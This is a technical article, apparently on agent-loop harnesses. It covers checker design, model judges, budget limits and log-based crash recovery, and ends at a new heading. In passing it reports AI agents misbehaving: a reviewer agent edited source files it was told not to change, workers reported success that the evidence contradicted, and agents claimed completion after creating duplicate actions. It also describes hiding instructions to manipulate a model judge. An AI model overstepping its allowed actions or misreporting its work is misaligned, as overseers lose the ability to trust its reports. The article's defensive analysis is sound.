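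The absence can also arise inside the checker. Another loop was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its checker took the abbreviations of known law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations that used them, and looked up each one it found. The search missed an invented case because its law report wasn't in the file, so the checker found no citations, and therefore no invalid ones, and passed the document. The evidence field should therefore include the number of items examined, because most readers would be suspicious of a pass with "0 citations examined" beside it.

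A check is *self-attested* if the party being checked supplies the value that decides the result. Suppose a checker requires that tests cover at least 80% of a program and reads the percentage from a file that the worker wrote. The worker can pass by writing a false number into the file, even if the threshold is strict and the checker confirms that the file exists. To prevent this, the checker has to measure the coverage itself.

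The harness's developers found three self-attested checks in their own software, including one in the evaluation record. The harness recorded which checker had made each decision, and the documentation claimed that it identified the checker without relying on the checker itself. But the code first read a name from the checker object, so a checker could have passed itself off as a different one, and the harness would have sealed the false name into a tamper-evident log. After the repair, the harness records the name it used to look up the checker.

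The authors report 47 defects in checkers that had already passed review and shipped. They break the total down as follows:

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| accepted defective work | 20 |
| still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| reported a rejection as "could not judge" | 11 |
| rejected good work | 2 |

The paper also refers to 47 "gates" and says every one was vacuous, but this breakdown fits neither description well. Rejecting good work and misreporting a rejection are not vacuous passes. The 14 checkers that failed again after a repair may also be among the 20 that failed before it, so it is safer to read 47 as a count of defects than of different checkers. The count excludes the three self-attested checks, which came from a separate review.

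The paper's full catalogue has 69 loops, and the authors tested 57 of them with mechanically altered files. They list 11 exclusions: four loops needed software that the package does not include, three needed external tools, three had requirements about the relation between two files, and one required that something be absent. Subtracting 11 from 69 would leave 58, but the paper subtracts 12 to reach 57. Its breakdown of the catalogue by type of checker adds up to 68, and 68 less 11 is 57. One loop may be missing from both lists, but the paper does not explain the difference.

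These figures cover only checkers that one team wrote, tested and repaired, so they do not show how common such defects are elsewhere. A later test with a new kind of altered file found more false accepts. The figures show that checkers can pass review and ship with such defects, which is a reason to record the evidence behind each verdict as well as the verdict.

### Adding a model as a judge

People who write loops can often turn a vague requirement into a fixed check. In the catalogue, "prose is readable" became an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which the catalogue describes as only a proxy. Where no reasonable proxy exists, a model can judge the work against a written description.

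An evaluation record should state what the judge could see and which tools it had, because a "pass" from a model that ran the build is different evidence from one based only on reading about it. As Nuko Nova Dynamics, which offers its own evaluator as an alternative, points out, the model behind Claude Code's goal command can only infer from the conversation whether a production build succeeded. FlowMCP's *Harness and /goal*, a specification for grading software, instead gives its judge a fresh context and read-only tools.

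The record should also include the judge's full reply and the rule that turned it into a verdict. If the reply has the wrong format, the harness should record "could not judge" rather than infer a verdict from it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend using a judge only alongside a fixed check and passing the work only if both pass it. They prove that this cannot add false accepts, however bad the judge is. An invented example shows why. A fixed check examines 100 defective and 100 good pieces of work, wrongly passes 5 of the defective ones and wrongly rejects 2 of the good ones. The team then adds a judge:

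- The 95 defective pieces that the check rejected stay rejected, whatever the judge decides. A judge that spots 3 of the other 5 reduces the false accepts to 2, and a judge that passes everything leaves them at 5.
- The 2 good pieces that the check rejected also stay rejected. If the judge rejects 9 other good pieces, the number of wrongly rejected pieces rises from 2 to 11.

For the same reason, there is a limit to what an attacker can gain by hiding instructions to the judge in the work. Even if the judge obeys and passes the work, the fixed check must still pass. The attacker could only hold up the loop by making the judge reject good work. If the harness accepted a pass from either one, an attacker could bypass the fixed check by manipulating the judge, and the paper's software refuses that setting.

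The proof concerns a given set of submissions, but an agent loop produces new ones after each rejection. If the judge wrongly rejects good work on attempt 1, and on attempt 2 the worker breaks something that both the fixed check and the judge miss, the loop delivers defective work. With the fixed check alone, it would have stopped at the good version. The paper does not discuss this case, but it notes that every further attempt gives a checker another chance to pass defective work. So a judge that rejects too much could, in some loops, make the delivered results worse.

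Wrongful rejections are also easy to overlook. The paper reports six defects, found by reading and trying out its checkers before the test collection was built. The documentation had mentioned three of the four that let bad work through and neither of the two that rejected good work. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but programmers may plausibly think more about the bad work their checks miss than about the good work they reject. The record should therefore keep the verdicts of the fixed check and the judge separately, so that an auditor can find the attempts that the check passed and the judge rejected, and read a sample of them.

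Bhardwaj and colleagues make no claim about how often model judges are wrong, since none of the checkers in their catalogue uses a model, but they report related evidence from 2026. In their companion study, one instance of a model handed its work to another instance of the same model, and in 90% of the missions in which either failed, both did. Using a different model weakened the link between their failures, while changing only the vendor did not. The study tested pairs of workers, so the figure may not carry over to a worker and a judge. It is still a reason for caution about the default settings in OpenAI's notebook, which use the same model for the agent and its judge.

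Models also misjudged individual cases. Five agents were asked to write subtly defective versions of finished work. One changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that the invoice no longer matched the order. The fixed check correctly passed the invoice because the two numbers are equal. Trusting the agent's report would have led to an unnecessary change to a sound check.

Two other agents reviewed the harness's code and found the three self-attested checks, which the harness's own tests could not have detected. But one of them, although told to make no changes, edited three source files while the other was reading them. A judge with tools should therefore work on its own copy, and the harness should compare the work's digest before and after the judgement.

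This evidence shows some ways a judge can fail, but not how often it does. A team that relies on a judge has to measure the judge's error rate on work of known quality, and measure it again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### The evaluation record of attempt 2

In the constructed example, the worker's repair on attempt 2 takes the discount from the first item in the order. This works for the "discount" case, but the program crashes on an order with no items.

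```
run / attempt      run-7 / attempt 2 of 4
check ran          10:09:31 to 10:09:34 UTC
work examined      digest d3b2...
requirement        "Make tests/test_total.py pass"
checker            pytest -x tests/test_total.py
                   pytest 8.4, environment digest 90fe...
checker's files    tests/test_total.py, digest 5f18...
                   no test configuration files
worker's files     src/total.py
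worker's messages  not given to the checker
cases expected     2 (discount, empty)
cases run          2 (discount passed, empty failed)
evidence           exit code 1, full output stored
                   "empty: expected 0.00, got IndexError
                   in src/total.py"
verdict            reject
decided by         fixed check (field written by harness)
model judge        none
worker's claim     "Success. The test passes."
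```

The digest of the work matches the one recorded at the end of the worker's turn, and the test file has the same digest in both records. The worker and the checker therefore used the same test file on the same program. They disagreed because the worker ran only one of the two test cases and the checker ran both.

The crash happened in `src/total.py`, which belongs to the worker, so the right verdict is "reject". A harness that treated every crash as a broken checker would have ended the run here, with $0.90 spent, and never made the successful third attempt. The exit code alone may not show whose code caused a crash. A syntax error in `src/total.py` would have stopped pytest while it was loading the tests, with the same exit code as a syntax error in the test file.

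Recording the number of expected cases helps catch a run that passes without checking everything. If a worker got pytest to skip the "empty" case, the run could still end with exit code 0, but the record would show that only one of the two expected cases ran.

On attempt 1 the checker stopped at the "discount" case, so that record would also show one case out of two. Together, the two records don't show whether the repair on attempt 2 broke the "empty" case or the case was already failing. The harness stored the files from attempt 1 under the digest a07e..., so an auditor can find out by running the "empty" case on them.

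## The budget outcome: what was allowed, what was used and why the loop stopped

When the checker rejected attempt 2, the constructed loop had used two of its four attempts and $0.90 of its $2.00 budget, so the harness started a third attempt. An auditor can use the budget outcome to check that decision and the later decision to stop.

### Limits and the fields that describe them

A loop may declare limits on five quantities, and each leaves something to define:

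| Limit | What the record has to define |
|---|---|
| attempts | whether a worker turn that never reached the checker counts |
| tokens | whether cached tokens and sub-agents count, and with what weight |
| money | which price list applies |
| time | whether the checker's running time counts |
| attempts without progress | what counts as progress |

For each limit, the harness should record the declared value, the amount used, the remainder and the scope, which may be one model call, an attempt, a session or the whole run. Toolkits use similar names for different scopes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents its Claude Agent SDK for building agents, defines a turn as one round trip in which the model requests tools and receives their results. The worker made five tool calls on attempt 2. If each took its own turn, a limit of four turns would have stopped the worker before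 it reran the test, while the loop's limit of four attempts would still have allowed two more attempts.

The record should contain both the limit in the settings and the limit the harness applied, even when the setting was left blank. The Claude SDK sets no limit on turns or money unless the developer does, whereas the harness in *Bounded Loops* replaces an empty time limit with one hour. An auditor who sees only a blank field cannot tell whether the run had no limit or a default one.

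A limit on one quantity cannot replace a limit on another. Lulla and colleagues relay a report that a loop for repairing failed builds used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. At the constructed example's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, that could have cost from $16 to $80, depending on how many tokens were charged at each rate.

Once per run, the harness should also record the stop state, the specific reason for stopping, any limit that ended the run and the location of any handover note.

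### Five stop states

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish five states in which a loop can stop. In the test-repair example they might arise as follows:

| State | Meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| done | the checker passed an attempt | attempt 3 passes | deliver the work |
| halted | a limit ended the run without a pass | the checker rejects all four attempts | raise the limit or change the task |
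| paused | the run is waiting for a person | the worker needs approval to install a package | approve or refuse |
| killed | a stop control ended the run | an operator presses stop | ask the operator |
| error | the checker or harness failed | the checker's test file is missing | repair it and rerun |

Only "done" is a claim about the work. A log with just "success" and "failure" would group the halted, killed and error runs together and have no suitable label for a paused one. If a scheduler then restarted every failed run, it would give the halted loop a new budget, rerun the loop with the missing test file and hit the same error, and restart a run the operator had just stopped.

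The state alone doesn't distinguish all the reasons a loop stopped, so the reason field has to record them. The paper defines "killed" as the firing of a kill switch, but its procedure also returns "killed" when the worker has changed a protected file, which calls for an investigation of the worker. "Halted" covers both stalled and exhausted runs, which Macedo lists separately.

An accurate record of a loop's final state and stop reason can still mislead. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four loops with agents from four providers. At first, one provider's agent used all four allowed attempts on every loop and halted, while the others passed on their first attempt. The setup caused these failures, though they looked like a finding about the provider's product. The researchers had not given the agent permission to write files, and it used a different folder as its workspace. When they tested it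 directly, it created a file in that folder and reported success. The checker had correctly rejected each attempt because the workspace it checked was unchanged. In the final experiment, all sixteen combinations of loop and agent passed on the first attempt. "Halted, attempts exhausted" was true of the earlier runs, but an auditor would have needed the refused file operations in the attempt traces to find the cause.

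### What current toolkits report

Current toolkits divide the outcomes differently. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode*, an independent guide to OpenAI's Codex, lists the states of a Codex goal. Qoder, which makes another agent toolkit, documents three result types. The table sets them beside those of the Claude SDK:

| State | Claude Agent SDK | Codex goals | Qoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| done | `success` | `achieved` | `success` |
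| halted | `error_max_turns`, `error_max_budget_usd`, `error_max_structured_output_retries` | `budget_limited` | `error_max_turns` |
| paused | no result type | `paused` | no result type |
| killed | `error_during_execution` | no separate state | no result type |
| error | `error_during_execution` | no separate state | `error_during_execution` |

The terms in the first row match only approximately. In the Claude SDK, `success` means that the model finished normally, by replying without requesting another tool. A Codex goal is `achieved` when the agent judges that it has met the objective. Neither status comes from an independent checker, so a harness built on these toolkits should store either one as the worker's claim.

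The Claude SDK returns the same result type when a request is cancelled and when the model service fails, so the harness has to record separately whether somebody stopped the run. Codex also has an `unmet` state for goals that an outside obstacle blocks, and none of the five matches it exactly. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* also lists clearing the goal and interruption among the reasons a goal can stop, but Vaughan's list of states does not separate these.

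The Claude SDK reports why the model stopped generating in a separate field, `stop_reason`. After a run hits its turn or money limit, this field holds the value from the last response before the limit, according to Anthropic's *stop reasons*. This value is easy to confuse with the loop's own reason for stopping. For example, `max_tokens` means that one response reached its maximum length, but the loop may have had most of its token budget left. Developers also have to check this field for refusals, which have no result type of their own.

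Qoder warns that later versions may add result types and advises developers to record any type they do not recognise. It also says that an unsuccessful result and a later program error may describe the same failure. The Claude SDK can likewise return an error result and then raise an exception for it, so a harness that logs both should link them to the same stop.

### How many attempts a single loop can make

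A loop makes no more attempts than its cap, as shown in the earlier termination argument. A limit on consecutive attempts without progress can stop it sooner. Let *m* be the cap, *w* the number of consecutive attempts without progress that the loop allows, and *j* the index of the last attempt that made progress, with *j* = 0 if none did.

After attempt *j* there is no further progress, by definition. Unless the loop has already stopped for another reason, it stops at attempt *j* + *w*, because by then *w* attempts in a row have achieved nothing. The cap stops it at attempt *m* in any case. The number of attempts is therefore at most

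min(*m*, *w* + *j*).

With a cap of 10 attempts and a window of 3, a loop that last makes progress on attempt 2 ends after at most 5 attempts. Nobody knows in advance which attempt will be the last to make progress, so before the run the operator can rely only on the cap of 10. Afterwards, an auditor can calculate the tighter limit and compare it with the number of attempts in the log.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the formula on one of their own loops with the same cap and window. They used a scripted worker that stopped making repairs after 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts, and the loop ended after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, as predicted. In nine further runs with different amounts of work, the loop also used the predicted number of attempts and never exceeded the cap. This shows that the software counts correctly in these cases, but the test did not involve a language model.

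The paper gives *j* two meanings. In the proof, it is the number of the last attempt that made progress, but in the description of the test, it is how many attempts made progress. The two values are the same if all the productive attempts come first, as they did in the test. If a worker makes progress on attempts 1 and 4 only, the first meaning gives a limit of 3 + 4 = 7 and the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. The loop would run until attempt 7, so an auditor who used the second meaning would report a violation that did not happen.

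The result also depends on how progress is measured. The proof bases progress on the checker's evidence, but the software checks whether the worker changed any files, so a worker that rewrites a comment on each attempt would appear to be making progress. The cap still stops the loop if the measure is poor, but the loop can waste attempts that the window should have saved.

### Repair rounds in a graph of loops

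Larger jobs may link several loops into a graph, where each loop starts once the loops it depends on have finished. Suppose loop A writes a specification, loop B writes a program from it and loop C writes the documentation, with caps of 3, 5 and 2 attempts. Without repairs, the graph can use at most 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 attempts.

Sometimes C cannot finish because of a fault in B's work. A repair sends the job back to an earlier loop, which runs again along with everything that depends on it, and restores their attempt caps. If the graph allows *R* repair rounds, there can be one original pass and *R* further passes. Each loop starts at most once per pass and stays within its cap, so the total is at most

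(*R* + 1) × (sum of the caps).

With *R* = 2, the three loops make at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. An operator can calculate this limit from the settings before authorising the run. It caps spending at $15 only if something also prevents each attempt from costing more than $0.50.

To show that the graph stops, Bhardwaj and colleagues count the repair rounds left and the attempts left, and compare the pairs by rounds first, then by attempts. Counting attempts alone is not enough, because every repair restores used attempts. An attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A repair may raise that number but uses up a round, so (2, 0) might become (1, 10), which is still the lower pair. Every step therefore lowers the pair, and this cannot continue forever. The argument assumes that every call returns, which a single loop also requires, and that no loop pauses to wait for a person.

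The bound can be higher than the actual maximum. If C may send work back only to B, then A never runs again, and the total is at most 10 + 7 + 7 = 24. The paper keeps the looser formula because an operator can evaluate it without tracing which loops depend on which.

All repairs in a run must count against one global limit, and no repair may reset the count. Suppose instead that B and C each have a limit of one repair, and that a repair resets the count of any other loop it reruns. C fails and sends the work back to B. This uses C's repair and restores B's. B then fails and sends the work back to A. This uses B's repair and restores C's, because C depends on A and is rerun too. B and C can alternate like this forever without either exceeding its limit.

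The danger comes from restoring the counters. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate it with two loops that repair each other, but their own definition rules out this example, because a loop may send work back only to an earlier loop. Separate repair limits that are never restored would also end the run, but they add up. If B and C are each allowed two repairs, together they could cause four rounds and up to 50 attempts. A single counter prevents this accumulation, provided the harness also recovers it from the log after a crash.

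### Where limits fail

The constructed loop can exceed its budget even when its check works as written, because it compares the money spent with the limit only before each attempt. If the checker had rejected attempt 3, the loop would have started attempt 4 with $0.65 left. Had that attempt cost $0.90, the run would have cost $2.25 against a limit of $2.00.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found this fault in their own time limits. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a time limit, which the harness displayed before the run and saved in the receipt, but compared with the clock only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt. A default timeout elsewhere in the software, which the loop had not declared, finally stopped it.

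This hid a second mistake, which was that most loops allowed too little time for real agents. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration worker took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds over 31 measured turns. At least half of those turns would have fitted within 60 seconds, so the paper's claim that no loop had time for even one real turn is overstated, but ten turns would not have fitted. The budget is now 90 seconds per attempt plus a reserve, and the harness stops a worker that reaches the limit during an attempt.

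The paper counts six cases in which the authors' own work declared a bound that nothing enforced. One was the limit on attempts without progress. The harness compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run when it should have used the state after the previous attempt. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt appeared to make progress, so for most types of worker the limit could never stop the loop.

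Reading the settings or the receipts would not have revealed either fault. The paper suggests asking, for each declared limit, which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it. With the new time check removed, a run with a 2-second limit took 60.1 seconds and the test failed. An auditor who has only the records can at least compare each attempt's duration with the declared limit.

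Limits on tokens and money are harder to enforce exactly, because the harness learns the final usage only when a response is complete. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex adds the usage to a shared ledger after each response, then ends the turn if no budget is left. The last response can therefore exceed the limit, and several agents working at once might each exceed it by one response. The record should show any overrun as a negative remaining budget rather than rounding it up to zero.

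A loop can also appear to exceed its limit when it hasn't. When Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness reaches a cap of ten attempts, it writes an eleventh row to record that it is stopping. Counting every row as an attempt therefore gives 11/10, one more than the limit allows. The error appears only in runs that reach the cap, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to check. The harness now marks on each row whether the worker ran, and an auditor should count only the rows where it did.

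A worker turn that ends because of tampering never reaches the checker, so it isn't an attempt under the paper's definition, but it still costs money. The record therefore needs to include the cost of every worker turn, even those not counted as attempts.

The harness should also record who set the limit that was reached. In *Bounded Loops*, the loop's author sets the time limit for the run, while the software's operator may set a shorter timeout for each turn. The outcome is "halted" if the run reaches the author's limit and "error" if a turn reaches the operator's, because the first may call for a larger budget and the second for a change to the installation.

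### A reserve for the handover

A loop that stops abruptly at its limit may leave nothing for the next run to build on. The next run then has to repeat the same discoveries, and a task that needs more than one budget may never finish. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of the time limit for a final turn in which the worker writes down what it tried and what remains to be done.

The reserve comes out of the declared limit. With a limit of 600 seconds and a reserve of 60, the worker has to stop its ordinary work after 540 seconds and has the remaining 60 to write the handover. An extra turn after the 600 seconds would have made the real limit longer than the declared one by an amount the settings did not show. The reserve must be less than half the limit, so that most of the time goes to the task. This was another bound that the software did not enforce. It allowed a reserve of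 exactly half whenever the limit was an even number of seconds, and its own test had accepted 30 seconds out of 60 as correct.

The time limit does not cut off the checker, because an interrupted check yields no verdict. A check that starts near the end can therefore use up the time reserved for the handover. For example, a check that starts at 540 seconds and takes 100 seconds ends at 640, which leaves no time for the handover. The whole run can last at most the declared limit plus the time allowed for one check. In the authors' configuration, a single check may take as long as the entire limit, so a loop that declares ten minutes could take up to twenty.

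The handover turn cannot change the stop state. If it fails or produces nothing, the run remains "halted". An operator's kill switch skips the handover turn, since somebody who presses stop presumably wants no more spending. The budget outcome should name the handover file and list the cost of writing it separately from the cost of the attempts.

Codex has a similar feature. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that it inserts a special prompt when a goal reaches its budget limit. Vaughan describes this prompt as an instruction to wrap up, sent after the token allocation runs out, which suggests that the wrap-up may use tokens beyond the limit. Codex can also show the model how much of its budget remains during the run, and the model may shorten its work in response. These reminders belong in the attempt trace with the rest of the context.

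### Counting tokens and money

Cost depends on the type of tokens used as well as the total. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* explains that writing tokens to the provider's cache costs more than ordinary input and reading them back costs less. The worker used 150,000 input tokens on attempt 2, for $0.30. If 100,000 of them had been read from the cache at an invented price of $0.20 per million, the input would have cost $0.12. The record therefore needs separate counts for ordinary input, cache writes, cache reads and output, along with the price of each.

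Several fields in the Claude SDK can lead to a wrong total:

- The `usage` field leaves out sub-agents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of the task. The fields for total cost and for usage by model include them.
- If the model requests several tools at once, several messages can carry the same identifier and the same usage figures, and adding them all counts one response repeatedly.
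- The output count on each of these messages is a placeholder from before the model wrote the response. The real count arrives only with the final result.
- When a run stops at its money limit, `usage` leaves out the response that crossed the limit. A run that stopped for overspending can therefore seem to have stayed within its budget.

Codex counts a weighted total of tokens across the main agent and its sub-agents, according to *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026). An auditor needs to know the weights to compare that total with a provider's raw token count.

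How to total the attempts' costs depends on whether the loop passes on feedback in a new session or by resuming the same one. If every attempt starts a new session, as in the constructed example, the Claude SDK would report $0.40, $0.50 and $0.45, and the harness should add them to get $1.35. If the loop resumed the same session each time, the SDK would report running totals of $0.40, $0.90 and $1.35. Adding these would give $2.65, and the loop would appear to have exceeded its $2.00 limit. Before Claude Code version 2.1.277, however, the total restarted at zero each time a session resumed, so adding the figures was correct. The record therefore needs the Claude Code version as well as the session identifier.

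The SDK's own spending limit doesn't count what a resumed session spent earlier. A developer who set it to $2.00 for each attempt would allow up to $8.00 over four attempts, or slightly more if an attempt's last response took it over the limit. To keep the whole run to $2.00, the harness has to set the limit for each attempt to the amount left, which would be $2.00, $1.60 and $1.10 for the three attempts.

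Failed calls also cost money. If a conversation breaks off halfway, the provider has still processed the tokens up to that point, so the harness must include the usage from error results and every retry. After a crash, the SDK may report a cost of zero. The harness should then record the cost as unknown and keep any usage data it can recover from earlier messages, which may include input tokens but not output tokens or sub-agent usage.

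Even a complete token count gives only an estimate of the bill. The SDK multiplies tokens by prices from a table that normally comes with the software and may be out of date or lack a new model. The session cost displayed in Claude Code uses standard list prices and, as Anthropic notes, does not reflect promotional prices or negotiated discounts. Anthropic refers users to its online console for the authoritative figures and tells developers not to bill customers from these estimates. The budget outcome should therefore have separate fields for the estimate, the price table used and the amount the provider eventually billed. The loop can enforce its limit only against the estimate, because the bill comes later.

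### The budget outcome of the example

The third attempt passed, and the harness completed the record for the run:

```
run                  run-7
started, ended       10:00:00, 10:14:20 UTC
settings             digest c3f8..., stored before the run

attempts             limit 4      used 3       left 1
money                limit $2.00  used $1.35   left $0.65
tokens               no limit     used 395,000 input

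56,000 output
time                 no limit     used 14 min 20 s
without progress     no limit

cost by attempt      $0.40, $0.50, $0.45
sessions             3 separate, so costs are added
cached tokens        none
sub-agents           none
retried model calls  none
prices               $2 per million input tokens
                     $10 per million output tokens
cost basis           harness's estimate
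provider's bill      not yet received

limits checked       before each attempt
stop state           done
reason               checker passed attempt 3
                     (see evaluation record 3)
limit that fired     none
handover             none
```

An auditor can recalculate the cost as $0.79 for input plus $0.56 for output, which matches the recorded $1.35. The attempt traces should contain three worker turns, one for each attempt counted here, and evaluation record 3 should contain the pass verdict.

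## Recovering a run from its log

The harness can complete a budget outcome only when the run stops. If the harness crashes first, it loses whatever it held only in memory, which may include the attempt count, the money spent and the feedback for the next attempt. A new process can continue the run only if it can work these out from what the old one saved.

A harness can use the run log as its only lasting state. It appends an entry for every event and never changes an earlier one. When it needs the current state, it starts from a fixed initial value and updates that value with each entry in order, a calculation programmers call a fold. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their harness this way, so even its displays are calculated from the log.

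A log can also store the complete new state with every accepted change, as Sterling (2026) describes in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*. A reader can then recover the latest state from a single entry, but the entries are larger.

### Resuming the example after attempt 2

Suppose that the harness in the constructed example had crashed just after attempt 2. Its log might contain these five events, from which a new process calculates the two columns on the right:

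| Entry | Event | Attempts left | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run starts: limits of 4 attempts and $2.00 | 4 | $2.00 |
| 2 | attempt 1 starts | 3 | $2.00 |
| 3 | attempt 1 ends: reject, $0.40 | 3 | $1.60 |
| 4 | attempt 2 starts | 2 | $1.60 |
| 5 | attempt 2 ends: reject, $0.50 | 2 | $1.10 |

The new process has 2 attempts and $1.10 left. Before it starts the worker, it takes the feedback for attempt 3 from evaluation record 2 and checks that the files still have the digest d3b2... If the counters had been held only in memory, the process would have started again with 4 attempts and $2.00. The run could have made 6 attempts, and a harness that kept crashing would have had no effective limit.

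The table counts an attempt when it starts. This matters if the harness keeps crashing during attempt 3. A harness that counted only finished attempts would have 2 attempts left after each restart and could retry forever, spending money that no entry records. Counting starts ends the run after two such crashes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a counter fail in this way when they tested repair rounds, in which a failed loop sends work back to an earlier one. Before allowing another round, their harness calculates from the log how many have been used. To find out whether their tests would catch a violation of this rule, they deleted the code that reads the count from the log. The test hung instead of failing, because a restart had reset the counter in memory and the run kept repairing without end.

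The team tested its own software, but any harness that resets a counter on restart has the same problem. The result also shows that a test can miss such a fault by hanging, which looks much like a slow machine. The paper recommends setting a deadline for each deliberately broken version and separately labeling versions that reach it.

### When the crash damages the log

A crash during a write can leave an incomplete last line in the log. Bhardwaj and colleagues' verifier reports this as a "torn tail", separately from signs that somebody edited the log. The design in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) closes the incomplete line and skips it when reading, so that no complete entry is lost. The paper labels each of its claims as tested, believed or open, and it labels this one as believed.

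A complete entry may also be lost if the power fails. The same paper reports having tested that its harness logs a call with side effects before the tool starts, but "logs" here means that the harness passes the entry to the operating system, which may not yet have written it to the storage device. Such an entry should still survive a crash of the harness.

Restarting is also risky if the old process is still running. Two processes that read the example's log would each find 2 attempts left and could make 4 in total. A harness can prevent this by accepting a new entry only if the log has not changed since the writer last read it. The slower process then gets an error and has to stop or read the log again.

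### L3M: resuming, rewinding and branching

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a runtime for agents that uses this check and stores its logs in Git. Each agent has one log, which begins with the system prompt and continues with messages, tool calls, results, budget changes and other events. A single process, the sequencer, repeats the following steps:

1. It collects new signals, such as a model's reply or the result of a finished tool, and appends those that are consistent with the log.
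2. It calculates from the log what should happen next, for instance a model call, a tool call or the end of the turn.
3. It saves that decision in the log.
4. Only then does it start the model call or tool, which later reports back with a new signal.

The decision is in the log before the action starts, so a new process can read there what the old one had begun. It closes the unfinished work as it would after a user's interruption and continues with the same four steps, so L3M needs no separate procedure for resuming.

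The same calculation also allows rewinding and branching. Reading entries 1 to 3 of the example gives the state after attempt 1, and a developer could branch there to try a different model. To rewind, L3M appends an entry that marks the turn to return to. The model's context then excludes what came after that turn, but the old entries remain in the log for an auditor.

Rewinding a loop doesn't undo its spending. A loop that enforces a budget therefore has to calculate the amount spent from every log entry, including retracted ones, even if the state shown to the model comes from a prefix of the log. If the example's loop rewound to entry 3 and calculated the money left from that prefix, it would get $1.60 and miss another $0.50 already spent on attempt 2. Designers have to decide whether a branch shares the original budget or gets its own.

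L3M is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties relevant to recovery:

- The sequencer starts each action that is due only once and has at most one model call open.
- Closing unfinished work after a restart has the same result as closing it after an interruption.
- After a rewind, nothing past the chosen turn remains in the model's view.
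- L3M can restore a file to its earlier contents, provided that Git returns the data it stored.

The event loop results apply to what the paper calls "the modelled sequencer". The authors note that starting an action once does not guarantee that its outside effect happens once. They argue, but do not prove, that the separate results combine into a sound runtime. They built the runtime and tested it on 37 benchmark tasks, measuring task success and the cost of reviewing tool calls. They did not report a test that kills the process at different moments, so the claim that L3M recovers from a crash at any instruction rests on the design and the proofs.

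### A crash between an action and its record

Suppose the example's loop also posts a comment on the bug report after its work passes. It records its intention first, then sends the request, then records the result. A crash can come at four points:

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | Is the comment posted? |
|---|---|---|
| before recording the intention | nothing about the comment | no |
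| after the intention, before the request | intention | no |
| after the comment appears, before recording the result | intention | yes |
| after recording the result | intention and result | yes |

The cases in the two middle rows leave identical logs. If the new process sends the request again, it may post the comment twice, and if it doesn't, the comment may never appear. Like the start entry for a tool call, the recorded intention shows only that the outcome is uncertain.

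If the harness instead recorded "comment posted" before sending the request, it would avoid duplicates but could skip a comment that was never sent. Logging alone cannot ensure that an action happens exactly once, because the log and the bug tracker are separate systems and the harness cannot update both in a single step. An exception is an action on the database that holds the log, because one transaction can save both the action's change and its log entry, or neither.

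The harness should at least pass on the uncertainty. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a call without a result either gets a placeholder result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or the session stops until a person resolves the call. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repetition until it has enough evidence of what happened.

### Keys and reconciliation

An idempotency key is an identifier that the harness sends with a request so that it can repeat the request safely. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. The harness has to save the key with the intention, because a new process that generated a different key would post a second comment.

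The harness also needs to resend the saved request, because the wording might change if the new process asked the model to write the comment again. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) calculates the key from the action's identifier and a digest of its content, so different wording would change the key. Some services instead reject a known key that arrives with different content.

If a service does not accept idempotency keys, the harness can query the service to check whether the action took effect. This is called reconciliation, and the result may be yes, no or unknown. A "no" is not conclusive, because the original request may still be in transit.

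*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking cannot solve this without a limit on how long a request may take. Suppose a request times out at 10:00, and either it was lost or it will take effect at 10:10. A harness that checks at 10:02 finds nothing in either case. If it resends the request at 10:03, it completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the second. Waiting until 10:15 would avoid this duplicate, but the request might instead take effect at 10:20, and for any waiting time there is a longer possible delay.

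If every request were guaranteed to take effect or fail within 60 seconds, and new data to appear in searches within another 120 seconds, the harness could wait three minutes, then search and trust the result. None of the tools in Li's benchmark documented a limit on processing time. The harness can avoid the wait by repeating a request with the same key until the service confirms it. Li proves that the request then takes effect exactly once, provided that the service implements the keys correctly.

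Li tested agents using nine models in 25,930 episodes on simulated services. When the service had performed an action but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. In a version where every write accepted a key, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it for the second. Having the harness attach the key is therefore safer than leaving it to the model.

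These figures come from a benchmark that injects faults, so they do not show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. But in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an auditor who wants to find duplicates has to check the service's own records.

Xu tested the mechanisms together by crashing a runtime at chosen points and comparing its log with a separate record of what the target database had done. In 200 crash or repeated-delivery cases, the full runtime never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 cases. With reconciliation switched off, the runtime still created no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 cases where it crashed after an effect. A version without the records of started and completed actions recovered in 200 of 300 cases, while the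 full runtime recovered in all 300.

The protection slowed the runtime to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. The runtime also refused to finish an action without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Xu, the sole author, tested his own runtime on a small database he controlled, so the figures may not hold for real services. But the experiment does show that a runtime can prevent duplicates without finding out what happened.

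### Three meanings of "replay"

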